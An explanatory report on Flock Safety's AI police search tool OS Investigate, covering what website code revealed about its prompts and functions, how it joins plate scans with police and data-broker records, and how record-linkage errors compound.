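# Flock's OS Investigate: what merging police records through 45 AI functions makes possible

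## Plate readers, police records and the AI tool that searches both

OS Investigate is an AI search tool for police. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company best known for its license plate cameras, is testing it with a small group of US law enforcement agencies. WIRED magazine described the tool in August 2026 after reviewing code from Flock's login pages, and The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026) relays the findings. According to that account, the tool can search vehicle scans together with case files, arrest records, 911 call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases, which hold names, addresses, phone numbers and relatives collected by data brokers. A vehicle scan gives the place and time at which a car passed a camera, while an arrest record gives a name. With the sources joined, an officer can start from a street corner and find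 a person, a home address and a list of relatives, which no single source would make possible.

### From a passing car to a stored record

A plate reader is a camera that photographs passing vehicles and turns each photograph into a searchable entry. Some are mounted on light poles, traffic lights or bridges, and others on patrol cars. *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains that an algorithm finds the plate in the image and reads its characters, and the system stores them with the date, time and camera's GPS position. Many systems also store the vehicle's type and color. Flock's cameras log the make, model and other identifying details too, Fortune (2026) reports, so an officer can search for a detail such as a bumper sticker.

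The entry describes a car. It holds no driver's name, and a name comes in only when somebody connects the plate to another record.

The US Border Patrol began using plate readers in the late 1990s, and police departments adopted them in the following decade, at first mainly against car theft. They checked each plate against a "hot list" of plates that police are looking for. When a camera reads a plate on the list, the system alerts an officer within moments. Agencies keep their own local lists, and the FBI supplies a national one drawn from its National Crime Information Center, a clearinghouse of criminal justice records. The FBI updates the national list twice a day. It covers stolen plates, stolen vehicles, vehicles used in felonies, and plates that the FBI's files associate with particular people. A match does not by itself justify an arrest. The Congressional Research Service notes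 that the officer must first confirm that the entry is accurate and up to date.

A hot list search starts from a suspicion that somebody has already recorded. It needs only the scans that match, so a system used for nothing else could delete the rest and keep no record of the vast majority of drivers. But agencies generally keep the other scans too, for a period that varies from place to place, so police can also search past records. They can look up where a plate has been, or search by location or by a vehicle's features without a plate. *Automated License Plate Readers*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, adds that vendors advertise the ability to identify travel patterns and to find vehicles that may be associated with one another. So some of the capabilities that have alarmed people about OS Investigate were on sale before language models were added.

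Large agencies adopted plate readers first. A 2020 federal survey found them in every police department serving more than a million residents, but in only about 22 percent of departments overall. Nearly 90 percent of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies had them, compared with 20 percent of all sheriffs' offices. Price probably explains part of the gap. One set of estimates puts a new device at $15,000 to $20,000, though software that reads plates through an agency's existing cameras can cost as little as $50 per camera.

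### The size of Flock's network

Flock started in 2017 and now runs what is probably the largest plate reader network in the country. The company told Axios that it has over 120,000 cameras, according to *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), published on August 17. Nine days later Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation with a letter to Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley. The letter, which his office published in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), says the network has over 120,000 cameras in 49 states and logs more than 20 billion scans a month. That works out to an average of about 5,500 vehicles per camera per day.

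These are Flock's own figures, but a volunteer map provides a rough outside check on the camera count. Volunteers working with an advocacy organization had mapped over 137,000 plate readers of all makes by the end of August 2026 and attributed more than 80 percent of them to Flock, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026). That is at least about 110,000 Flock cameras. A volunteer map will miss some cameras and include others that have been removed, so the two counts agree about as well as anyone could expect. Nobody outside the company seems to have a comparable check on the number of scans.

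The total matters to a small town because Flock's customers can share their data, either directly with chosen agencies or through statewide and nationwide networks. A department with a dozen cameras may be able to search many more. A council member deciding on a contract can therefore learn little from the number of cameras in town about what local officers can look up, or which agencies elsewhere can look up the town's drivers.

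### Why police records sit apart, and what joining them means

A police department stores more than plate scans. A computer-aided dispatch system logs 911 calls and the police response to them. Investigators keep case files in a separate records management system, and jails have their own databases. A detective who wants everything the department holds about one address may have to log in to each system and compare the results by eye.

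Data fusion means combining records from separate sources so that one search can cover them all. Flock gives a small example in *Why Public Safety Needs a New Kind of Platform* (2025). A detective working on burglaries in three towns gets a tip at 7:12 in the morning, consisting of a partial name and a victim's hunch. By 7:17 she has connected the name to a vehicle, an address and three open cases. The example is a fair picture of how data fusion works. A plate reader database has no names, so the partial name would have been nearly useless there, and a search of case files might never have turned up the vehicle. But the example is advertising, and it leaves out the difficulty that a partial name usually fits several people.

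Police combined data long before Flock offered to do it. New York City's police department built its Domain Awareness System with Microsoft, and that system brings together cameras, plate readings, 911 calls and arrest records. A company like Flock offers a version connected to a national camera network to departments that could never have commissioned their own.

An operator building such a tool can either copy all the records into one large database or leave them where they are and query every system for each search. Flock says that Nova, its earlier fusion product, takes the second approach and so keeps copying to a minimum. In principle, that should help with stale data, since a correction in the original system reaches the next search. But it does little to limit what an officer can learn, because the search still brings a person's records together on one screen.

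### How a language model calls functions

Fusion software of the older kind still leaves much of the work to the officer, who picks the search form, fills it in and decides what to look up next. In OS Investigate a language model can take over some of those choices. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. It cannot open a police database by itself. Developers get around this by writing a set of functions, each one a defined operation such as a database query, and giving the model a description of what every function does and which inputs it needs. (Some accounts call these functions "tools.")

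A one-sentence request can lead to searches of two databases. In a hypothetical example, an officer asks whether any camera has seen a certain stolen truck this week and whether there is an open case on it. The model picks a function that looks up plates and outputs the plate number and dates in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the result to the model as text. The model then picks a function that searches case files, fills in its inputs, and continues this way until it has enough information to write an answer.

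The functions therefore determine what data such a tool can reach, more than the model's general ability does. If developers have written no function for tax returns, the model cannot fetch them, however the officer phrases the request. WIRED found 45 functions available to OS Investigate in the code, a count repeated by Kresak (2026) in *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate*, a story for the Daily Caller News Foundation. They cover plate scans, camera metadata, arrest records, case files and 911 dispatch logs, among other things. The list shows the most the tool could reach. Flock's servers may still block a particular call from a particular officer, and code from a login page would not reveal that.

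Letting the model choose also adds a new source of error. It can select the wrong function or enter the wrong date, and later steps will use the faulty result as if it were correct. A person running the same searches by hand also makes mistakes, but at least knows which searches they ran.

### From Flock Nova to OS Investigate

Flock developed this capability in stages. Flock Safety says its *FlockOS* platform puts plate reader alerts, video, patrol car locations and dispatch alerts on a single map, and that more than 3,000 law enforcement agencies use it. The map helps them watch events as they happen, but it connects the data only in a limited way, because a person still has to notice that two dots are related.

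Flock Nova, announced on February 13, 2025, was the larger step. The platform would combine data from Flock's devices, dispatch systems, records management systems and "open-source intelligence," meaning information gathered from publicly available sources (Flock Safety, 2025). Agencies that signed an opt-in agreement could also share dispatch and case records across jurisdictions. Early access began the same week.

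Three months later, leaked internal material described the product more bluntly. The news site 404 Media obtained slides, chat messages and a recording of a meeting, and reported on them in *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*. In the recording, an employee explained that police would be able to "jump from LPR to person" (LPR means license plate reader) and from there to other people related by marriage or gang affiliation. According to one message, there were 20 data sources, and agencies could switch each one on or off. Flock confirmed to 404 Media that some agencies were already using Nova in the early access program.

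Flock had for years assured the public that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals," as quoted by The Next Web. That assurance offers drivers little comfort if software using the camera data attaches a name to the plate, even though it can be read as literally true of the cameras themselves.

The part of the leak about stolen data caused an uproar inside the company. Employees had discussed feeding Nova information from data breaches, including a 2021 breach of the parking app ParkMobile. "I was pretty horrified to hear we use stolen data in our system," one of them wrote, and asked what would happen if somebody stole data from Flock. On May 30, 2025, a little over a week after the first story, the company told its staff that it would not supply such data, at a meeting 404 Media covered in *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*. An executive said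 the company had explored the idea because "investigators told us they wanted to do it" for cases involving crimes against children and human trafficking, but had rejected it after an internal policy review.

Flock published its own account the same day in *Correcting the Record* (2025), where it complained that the reporting rested on rumors and early product discussions. According to the post, Flock supplies Nova with public records, open-source intelligence and plate reader data. Agencies can connect their own case, dispatch and jail records, plus those of any other agency that agrees to share. The company likens the result to a long-serving assistant who knows where every paper in the filing room is, and says that Nova works with data an agency "already has access to and is using." That description fits the agency's own files well enough but fits the rest badly, since a filing room does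 not normally contain the neighboring county's case files or a supplier's collection of public records.

Flock also promised only that it would not supply breached data itself. In the same post, the company acknowledged that some early users already had such data from elsewhere, and it did not say that Nova would prevent them from using it. In December 2025 (the date given in the encyclopedia entry *Flock Safety*), an independent researcher reported that code for Nova's interface still contained a source named "Dark Data," with search fields for Social Security numbers, credit card numbers and similar information. H.C. van Pelt, in *License Plate Reader Company Flock Said It Does Not Use Dark Web*, cited this as proof that the company had misled the public. The finding falls well short of proof, because interface code can remain after a plan is cancelled or serve data that an agency supplies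 itself, and a search field doesn't establish that any data lies behind it. It does give an agency's lawyers a good reason to ask Flock to confirm in writing which sources are switched on.

OS Investigate, which Flock first called Nightshift, became publicly known in August 2026. Its sources overlap heavily with Nova's, and the two presumably have some shared origins, though the overlap doesn't show that one runs on the other. Flock also sells a similarly named "Investigate" bundle, advertised in *Big City AI Tools on a Budget*, which includes a Nova component and appears to be a separate product. It's worth checking which of the two a purchase order means. A Flock spokesperson told WIRED that OS Investigate is separate from the plate reader product and that its capabilities may change before any wider release.

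Its future is less certain than it looked in the summer. Flock is cutting nearly 400 jobs, 28 percent of its workforce, after growing more slowly than it expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). In *An Important Update on Our Team*, Flock Safety said on December 2 that it would refocus on drones, "responsible" plate reading and community safety. The product menu on the company's website that day listed a product called Investigations Manager, but neither Nova nor OS Investigate.

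## What the website code shows and what it cannot show

Almost everything the public knows about OS Investigate comes from one investigation by WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron and the pseudonymous security and privacy researcher Buchodi. They used more than 450 files that Flock's login pages sent to visitors to build a mock-up of the tool's interface. They had no access to the tool itself, according to Gizmodo's account of WIRED's findings, *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*, so they never ran a real search or saw a real result. Their work is good evidence of what Flock designed but much weaker evidence of how police officers use it.

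### Why a login page contains so much

When someone opens a modern web page, a server sends code to their browser, which runs it to draw the menus, buttons and forms. The company has to send this code for the page to work, and anyone who receives it can read it.

The reporters used files exposed through Flock's own login pages, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. The site presumably sent the code for its inner pages along with the login form. Companies can hold that code back until a user signs in, but many don't because splitting up the program takes extra work. When they don't, a visitor without an account receives the empty search forms but can't run the searches.

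The police records stay on servers, which should release them only to an account with permission to see them. Reading the interface code is a bit like reading a hospital's blank admission form, which shows what the hospital asks patients but contains no information about any of them.

The files came from Flock's own pages, although the headline of *New Flock AI tool allows cops to search for suspects* (Corvin, 2026), a Cybernews story, includes the word "Leaked", which suggests an insider or a break-in. The difference affects how far to trust the files, because someone who leaks documents chooses which ones to pass on and may leave out others. Flock can replace the code at any time, so anyone who wants to rely on it later needs a dated copy.

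### What the 69 prompts and 45 functions tell us

According to Gizmodo, the interface contains 69 prewritten prompts, and an officer can edit each one before submitting it. A typical prompt has blanks for a neighborhood and a number of days. The Next Web reports that 19 of the prompts WIRED examined focus on patterns, and that 14 need no license plate, name or physical description.

These prompts are probably the most revealing part of the code. People can use a general-purpose language model in ways its developers never considered, so a list of its possible uses is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. But somebody at Flock wrote each of these prompts and put it where an officer would see it, which is unlikely to be accidental. The prompts could more plausibly be drafts, since software in testing often contains features that never reach customers, and some of the 69 may be experiments that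 Flock has already dropped.

The prompts don't limit what officers can ask, because officers can rewrite them. The functions come closer to a limit, since the model can fetch only what a function lets it fetch. The count of 45 functions comes from Kresak, relaying WIRED. The Next Web, Gizmodo and Engadget don't give the count, so it rests on one secondhand report, although The Next Web also mentions the record types that Kresak lists.

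The exact number of functions matters little. One developer might write a single function that searches every police record, while another might write ten narrow ones for the same job, so a tool with five broad functions could reach more than a tool with 45 narrow ones. Council members and auditors should care about the list of record types. Even that list may be incomplete, because the code sent to the browser only has to list functions that the interface uses or displays, and Flock's servers could hold others.

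### What stays on Flock's servers

The Next Web reports that the code did not show the instructions Flock gives the model or the checks Flock's servers apply. Both could greatly affect how the tool works.

Developers normally give a language model hidden instructions before it receives a user's request. These might cover which questions to refuse or how to describe uncertain results. For example, Flock's instructions could require the model to label every connection between two vehicles as unconfirmed, or they could tell it to name the most likely suspect. The menus and forms would look identical in either case, but an officer would get very different answers.

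When an officer submits a search, the server can check the officer's permissions and reject the search. Good developers put important checks on the server, where the company controls them, so the absence of a check from the interface code is weak evidence that no check exists. For example, Gizmodo reports that the tool asks for a reason for each search but doesn't appear to require any particular length or detail. The server might reject an empty or meaningless reason, or it might accept anything.

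The code also doesn't show which functions work. A developer can name and describe a function months before anyone connects a database to it, and a function for ballistics results is useless to a department that hasn't connected any ballistics data. The published accounts don't name the agencies in the test.

The website code cannot show how police actually use the product. That evidence usually comes from search logs. For *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, 404 Media reviewed data on past police searches and found that departments had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to look for specific people. One search was for a "person on skateboard." Nobody seems to have published comparable logs for OS Investigate.

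Logs can also show where practice differs from a written rule. In early September WIRED reconstructed another part of Flock's software from code delivered to police officers' browsers. The interface blocks some search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. Yet 404 Media found that officers' searches for people sometimes mentioned the target's race. The code alone can't show whether Flock added the block after those searches or the block misses some of them.

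TechRadar also describes warnings that AI can make mistakes and an agreement screen with a notice that the system records all of an officer's queries. TechRadar doesn't identify this interface as OS Investigate, so the tool may not have the same safeguards. An auditor would also have to see the records, because the notice alone doesn't prove that queries are recorded.

### Flock's reply

Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel replied to WIRED, and other outlets reported different parts of the reply. The Next Web reports that Flock is developing OS Investigate with a small group of law enforcement partners. Gizmodo, quoting WIRED's summary, reports that Flock calls it "a separate product from Flock’s license-plate reader technology" and says it helps investigators "work across information their agencies already have access to." Flock also said the interface and capabilities may change before general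 release. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* quotes the company as saying that current capabilities "may not reflect" what it eventually sells.

Flock did not dispute the features that WIRED described. That doesn't confirm WIRED's description, but Flock does object to reports it thinks are wrong, as it did with 404 Media's reporting on Nova.

Flock would probably have objected again if WIRED had invented a major feature, but the lack of an objection doesn't confirm every prompt in the report.

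The phrase "separate product" describes how Flock packages OS Investigate, not what data it uses. The tool searches plate scans, and Kresak reports that it is hosted on FlockOS, the company's map platform. A council that has negotiated limits on its plate readers should check whether those limits also cover OS Investigate's searches of the same scans.

The phrase "already have access to" is as loose here as it was in Flock's description of Nova, since it can include other agencies' files and a data broker's. The warning that features may change could mean that Flock removes the most controversial searches or adds new ones, so a description from August 2026 can't be treated as current.

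### Langley's demonstration to police chiefs

In October 2025, ten months before WIRED's story, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, showed much of this to police chiefs at the International Association of Chiefs of Police conference in Denver. The tool was then called Nightshift. An article about the event in Police1, a news site for police officers, quotes no critics and ends by sending readers to Flock's website, so it is close to Flock's own account. It is useful for checking whether WIRED misread the code, though it is a poor guide to how well the tool works.

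Langley's main example was a series of armored truck robberies. He said he could search every camera in the city, identify cars tailing the trucks, check police records for prior arrests and notify someone, "all in under a minute." In the live demonstration, the tool also mapped vehicles' recent movements and extracted vehicle details from an uploaded wanted notice. Police1 reports that Nightshift searched data through Nova, so the two products shared more than similar sources at that point. It is unclear whether OS Investigate still works that way.

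| WIRED's findings, as other outlets report them | Langley's presentation, as Police1 reports it |
|---|---|
| Requests in ordinary language, with 69 prewritten prompts | Requests in ordinary language, with prompts that agencies can share |
| Access to plate scans and arrest records | Vehicle movements checked against arrest records |
| A search for vehicles seen near a known vehicle | A search for vehicles "tailing" a high-risk target |
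| Access to 911 dispatch logs | A list of recent burglaries, with no source named |
| Pattern searches without a plate, name or physical description | No clear example |
| Names, relatives and phone numbers from commercial identity databases | No example |

The presentation supports the code findings in the first three rows well. It shows that Flock had a version that could do these things in front of an audience, at least with data and examples the company had chosen. Flock Safety also lists records systems and 911 among the sources FlockOS connects, so there is little reason to doubt that the company can join them to plate scans.

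The last two rows contain much of what has alarmed critics, and the presentation does little to confirm those features. The public evidence for them is the code, plus the fact that Flock didn't dispute it. That is enough to justify asking a police department about the features, but not to say that a particular department has used them.

Langley also promised the chiefs that a person could retrace everything Nightshift does, because "In court, you can’t say, ‘The AI said he’s a suspect.’" The interface code cannot show whether this is true. If the promise holds for OS Investigate, each lead should have a record of the searches behind it, and a defence lawyer can reasonably ask for that record.

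### Common misreadings

The most misleading error is about how widely the tool is used. *Flock Safety's AI Surveillance Tool Enables Widespread Driver Tracking and Rights Violations*, an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, describes OS Investigate as "deployed across 6,000 US communities." The Next Web and Engadget make clear that this is roughly the number of communities with Flock cameras. The tool itself is in testing with a small group of agencies. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the organization's official view.

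The same entry attributes abuses such as stalking to OS Investigate. The stalking cases that The Next Web and Gizmodo mention involve officers' use of plate readers, and neither outlet connects any of them to OS Investigate. The cases are a good reason to worry about what officers might do with a more powerful search, but they aren't evidence that anyone has abused this tool.

The published accounts describe searches based on where and when cameras recorded a vehicle. Headlines about finding people by "how they drive" can also mislead, because they suggest that the software studies speeding or swerving.

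Some accounts say that Noel Pichardo, a former police officer, "reviewed the software" for WIRED. The reporters had no access to the live tool, so he presumably reviewed the mock-up and the prompts. His conclusion that Flock "literally tracks people" is an experienced officer's judgement of the design. According to Engadget, Buchodi was more cautious, telling WIRED that the tool could flag many innocent activities but might also be quite useful to investigators.

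Accounts differ on when the story appeared. The Next Web dates it to Tuesday, August 18, 2026, and Gizmodo to Wednesday, August 19. The difference doesn't affect the findings, but anyone citing the investigation in a formal document should check the date.

### Documents that would answer the open questions

A handful of documents would settle most of what the code leaves open:

- The signed test agreement, or the order form and emails that set up the trial, would show whether an agency has the tool. A council can start by asking its own police department.
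- A dated list of the functions and data sources that Flock has switched on for the agency would show what the tool can reach there. Contracts with data brokers and sharing agreements with other agencies would fill in the rest.
- The model's hidden instructions, with a record of changes, would show how Flock tells it to behave. Flock may well call them a trade secret, in which case an independent auditor might have to read them under a confidentiality agreement.
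- A description of the server's permission checks would show what Flock intends to block. Results from supervised tests, using requests that the server ought to refuse, would show whether it does.
- Audit logs would show how officers use the tool, provided they record both the officer's request and every function the model called. A log of the request alone would leave out the searches that the model chose for itself.

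Public records requests have already produced logs of ordinary Flock searches. Some police departments released logs without removing the license plates, which exposed details of millions of searches and many active investigations, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Flock responded by threatening a website that had exposed the problem and by limiting what the public can get through such requests. A requester who wants to know how often officers use a tool, and for what stated reasons, usually doesn't need the plates and can say so in the request.

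Congress may learn more. In a letter dated August 26, Senator Josh Hawley asked Flock to produce documents by September 8. The requests cover police access, data handling, accuracy, security, contracts with local governments and any known or suspected misuse since 2021, according to Solender's Axios story *Scoop* (2026). They also cover any data besides license plates that the cameras may collect. OS Investigate isn't named in the body of the letter published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, so Flock could conceivably answer much of it without describing the tool. Flock said it would respond directly to the questions, but the letter is only a request. To issue a subpoena, Hawley would need his subcommittee's Democratic leadership to agree.

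## What each kind of record adds and how the records are joined

No published account lists the 45 functions. Together, Kresak and The Next Web name seven categories of data that the tool can reach, and there may be others. Flock Safety advertises that FlockOS also connects drones and gunshot detectors, but no account mentions a function for either, so an auditor should ask whether one exists.

Each category answers a different question on its own and fills a gap in the others.

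| Record | Who creates it | Question it answers alone | What it adds once joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate scan | A camera, automatically | Did this car pass here, and when? | A place and time for people whom police know only from paperwork |
| Camera metadata | Presumably Flock and the camera's owner | Where is this camera, and whose is it? | A way to judge what a sighting, or the lack of one, means |
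| Arrest record | The agency that made the arrest | Have police arrested this person, and for what? | A name with a criminal accusation attached |
| Case file | Officers and detectives | What do police know about this incident? | Everyone with a part in the incident, including victims |
| Dispatch log | Call-takers and dispatchers | What did somebody report, and when? | A time and place to look up in other records |
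| Ballistics result | Firearms examiners and technicians | Did one gun fire at both scenes? | A connection between incidents with no known person in common |
| Commercial identity database | Data brokers | Where does this person live, and with whom? | Details of people who have no police record |

### Plate scans and camera metadata

The most obvious fault in a plate scan is a misread plate. Plate reader software confuses 0 with O and 2 with 7, and dirt or a plate holder can also cause misreads, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute is a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers. CBS News also lists glare and misaligned cameras as causes.

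How often this happens is less clear. Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass, and the Institute for Justice concludes that the network must produce well over a billion inaccurate readings a month. That estimate is probably too high, because cameras may store nothing for some of the other seven plates instead of recording them wrongly. BGR's *How Often Are Toll Cameras Wrong?* cites a Washington State study that credited toll cameras with "greater than 95% accuracy" as of 2024, which suggests that a failure rate of a few percent is normal for the technology. Independent figures for Flock are hard to get. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) paper by Stanley and Yu (2026), reports that Flock controls its cameras through the cloud and has been able to keep the research company IPVM from testing them.

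Alerts are wrong much more often than scans. The Roseville Police Department in California counted 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 of them, or 71 percent, were misreads. This can happen even when cameras read nearly every plate correctly, because hardly any passing car is on a hot list. Correct readings therefore rarely set off an alert, while a misread that matches a wanted plate always does. Roseville reports that no misread led to a stop, because a dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate. A merged search for something rare has the same problem and needs the same check.

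A correctly read plate can also mislead officers if the record it matches is out of date. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate readings of cars that turned out not to be stolen, compared with 337 recoveries of stolen vehicles. A car stays on California's statewide list until the agency that entered it removes it. The police department blamed late updates by other agencies and by owners, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*.

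Camera metadata is the least well described category. It presumably covers where a camera is, who owns it and whether it is working. Without it, a search can't show whether a car never came or the camera was switched off. It also helps with double counting. The Los Angeles review started with about 50,000 alerts and ended with 5,911 different plates, partly because several patrol cars at one scene had all photographed the same vehicle. A tool that counts sightings without checking which cameras made them could count one parked car as several visits. The most likely error is an outdated entry for a camera that has been moved.

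### Arrest records and case files

An arrest record shows whom police arrested, when, and on what charge. It doesn't show that the person committed the crime, and often it doesn't show how the case ended. The *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2020*, by SEARCH, a national consortium for justice information, found that in 49 states and the District of Columbia, an average of 69 percent of arrests in the state database had a final outcome on file. For the other 31 percent, someone reading the file can't tell whether the person was convicted, the charge was dropped, or the case is still open. A local department's arrest file may well be less complete, since prosecutors and courts decide the outcome after the police have finished.

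The missing outcomes matter for one of the prewritten prompts. According to The Next Web, it is an instruction to find people arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them. If outcomes were missing at random, only about a third of people with three arrests would have an outcome on file for all three (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33). The real share is probably lower for arrests this recent, because courts take months. So the results may include people whose charges prosecutors have dropped, and the officer may have no way of seeing that the charges were dropped.

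Case files contain much more and are less structured, with officers' reports, witness statements and notes. Stanley and Yu list field interview cards, protection orders and tips from the public among the older kinds of police records that departments now keep digitally. They also point out that police often investigate people they never arrest, and that they collect information about relatives, neighbors and coworkers in the process. A case file is therefore the best single source on an incident, but a person's appearance in one is a weak reason to suspect them.

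The typical fault in joining case files is losing track of each person's role. A victim, a witness and a suspect may each appear only as a name attached to a case number. If a search links a man to four burglaries, he could be the burglar or the landlord of the four apartments where the burglaries happened.

Fields that record what police did can be just as unreliable. In the Los Angeles patrol cars, officers choose the outcome of an alert from a list, and the software enters "no action taken" if they choose nothing. The Office of the Inspector General also found 1,182 alerts where the recorded action did not match what had happened, often because several cars responded and each officer entered something. Its staff could spot these problems because they knew how the form worked, but software that reads the finished table has only the recorded answers, which all look definite.

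### Dispatch logs and ballistics results

A dispatch log entry, typed in a hurry from a caller's account, gives the time of the call, an address, the type of incident and which officers went. It is valuable in a merged search because an investigator needs a precise time and place to look anything up in plate scans. But callers can be mistaken, and some lie. A call about gunfire may turn out to be about fireworks, and the correction may appear only in the report the officer writes afterward. If a search finds the log entry but not the report, its results will include a shooting that never happened.

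Flock also sells a product that gives police live 911 audio, transcripts and the caller's location (Flock Safety, *Flock911*). Published accounts of OS Investigate don't indicate whether it can read those transcripts. If it can, the text it reads would contain the transcription software's errors as well as the caller's.

For ballistics results, examiners compare the marks that guns leave on fired cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun was fired at two scenes. A match can connect two shootings that have no known suspect, vehicle or witness in common, which no other source on the list can do as directly. It doesn't identify who fired, and the gun may have changed hands between the shootings.

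Examiners are fairly accurate under test conditions. In a 2014 study at Ames Laboratory in Iowa, David Baldwin and colleagues gave 218 examiners cartridge cases to compare. When the cases came from different guns, examiners wrongly declared a match about 1 percent of the time and called about a third of the comparisons inconclusive. But examiners haven't confirmed every possible match. The federal ballistics network calls a possible match from digital images a "lead" and one that an examiner has confirmed under a microscope a "hit." No public account shows whether OS Investigate receives leads, hits or both. If a database stores both simply as a match, someone searching it can't tell which matches an examiner confirmed.

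### Commercial identity databases

Data brokers try to compile files on everyone from public records and commercial sources, and they sell access to those files. Stanley and Yu call purchased data perhaps one of the most significant flows into police departments, and report that Flock plans to connect its system to brokers that offer "people lookup." Of the seven categories, broker data probably makes the most difference to an ordinary driver, because it can supply a name and address for someone who has never been arrested and doesn't appear in any case file.

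The typical error in a broker's file is an outdated address. About a tenth of Americans move each year, so even a year-old file will have the wrong address for many of them. A broker can also merge two people with similar names into one profile or list a former partner as a current member of the household.

In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that about one in five consumers in its study had an error on a credit report that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. Credit bureaus, like people-search companies, assemble profiles from many sources, but federal law requires the bureaus to let people see and dispute what they hold. A people-search file that nobody has disputed is unlikely to be more accurate than a credit report.

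### Exact keys and probable matches

Software that combines these sources has to match the records that belong together, which is called record linkage. This is easy when both records contain the same reliable identifier, or exact key. In an example from Southern Software, which sells police software, dispatch assigns an incident a number when the call comes in, and the records system assigns a case number later. If the case file stores both numbers, software can join it to the call without guesswork.

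Records about people are harder to join. Fingerprints are the best way police have to link records to a person, and state criminal history systems mostly rely on them. Goggins and DeBacco (2024), in *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, define "positive identification" as identification by fingerprints or similar physical traits. They write that names and ages "are not reliable" because different people can share them. But plate scans, 911 calls and data brokers' files don't contain fingerprints, so for most of the joins that make OS Investigate new, software has to use names, birth dates and addresses instead.

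The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out how to judge whether two records belong to the same person in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), which is still the standard starting point. Their method compares the records field by field. For each field, it uses the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person and the probability that it agrees by chance when they don't. Dividing the first by the second gives the weight of the evidence when the field agrees. A match on a rare surname counts for much more than a match on a common one, because strangers seldom share a rare surname.

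In a hypothetical example, software searches a file of 100,000 people for one man by his name and year of birth.

| Field | Agrees if it is the same person | Agrees by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Surname | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| Year of birth | 95% | 1.25% | 76 |

If the fields are independent, their ratios multiply, so agreement on both first name and surname has a ratio of 17,100. Even so, in a file of 100,000 people, about five strangers will share both names, so a record that agrees on both has only about a 15 percent chance of being the right one. Requiring the year of birth to match as well rules out nearly all the strangers and raises the chance to about 93 percent.

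Under the stricter rule, the software misses the man's own record in almost one search out of five, because typing errors and nicknames mean that all three fields agree only about 81 percent of the time. A missed link is a failure to join records of the same person, and a false link joins records of two different people. Loosening the rule reduces missed links but produces more false ones.

The 93 percent figure also applies only if the man is in the file. If he has never been arrested and the file contains arrest records, every match is a false link. With these numbers, about one search in 16 for such a person would still bring up a stranger's record.

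Fellegi and Sunter's rule sorts pairs of records into links, non-links and possible links that a clerk has to review. They proved that, for given limits on false links and false non-links, their rule leaves the smallest possible group for review. The method works only if someone does the reviewing. One of the most useful things an auditor could find out is whether OS Investigate sets possible links aside for review or presents them in the same way as certain ones.

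Police sometimes prefer to accept false links. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes an explanation, apparently from Flock's side, of why an alert for the plate 34 DTM went off for a car with the plate 34 10 DTM. The system counts partial matches because police asked for that, since they sometimes have only part of a plate, and officers are supposed to notice the difference. This is defensible when a person checks the photograph straight away, but much worse when software passes the match on to another database.

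False links can also arise between relatives, who often share a surname, an address and a car. The calculation above treats these fields as independent, but for relatives, three matches may be little stronger evidence than one. In Redmond, Washington, police detained the wrong man in August 2025 after data in Flock's system linked a suspect's vehicle to the suspect's innocent father, according to the Institute for Justice.

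### Why a chain of good links can be unreliable

A merged search usually needs several links in a row. Suppose a camera photographs a car near a burglary, and an officer wants to know who was driving, whether that person has an arrest record and where they live now. The numbers below are invented, except for the 93 percent from the example above.

| Step | Chance that this step is right | Chance that everything so far is right |
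|---|---|---|
| The camera read the plate correctly | 98% | 98% |
| The ownership record is up to date | 95% | 93% |
| The owner was driving | 85% | 79% |
| The arrest record belongs to the owner | 93% | 74% |
| The address is current | 90% | 66% |

About one finished profile in three contains an error, even though each step is at least 85 percent accurate and most people would rely on any one of them. An officer who ran ten cars through this chain could expect three or four faulty profiles, with no sign of which ones they were.

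Multiplying the percentages assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is rarely quite true. If the errors all fall on the same few profiles, the chain is right 85 percent of the time, the same as its weakest step. If they never fall on the same profile, they add up to 39 percent, and the chain is right 61 percent of the time. So the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption. Even a perfect chain only establishes who drove past a camera, which is weak evidence of involvement in a nearby burglary.

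Joining records can also reduce errors, which is a serious argument for it. If a camera photographs a red hatchback with a plate registered to a white van, a system with both records can flag the mismatch. An address is more likely to be right if a second source confirms it. A department that keeps its records in separate systems may never compare them.

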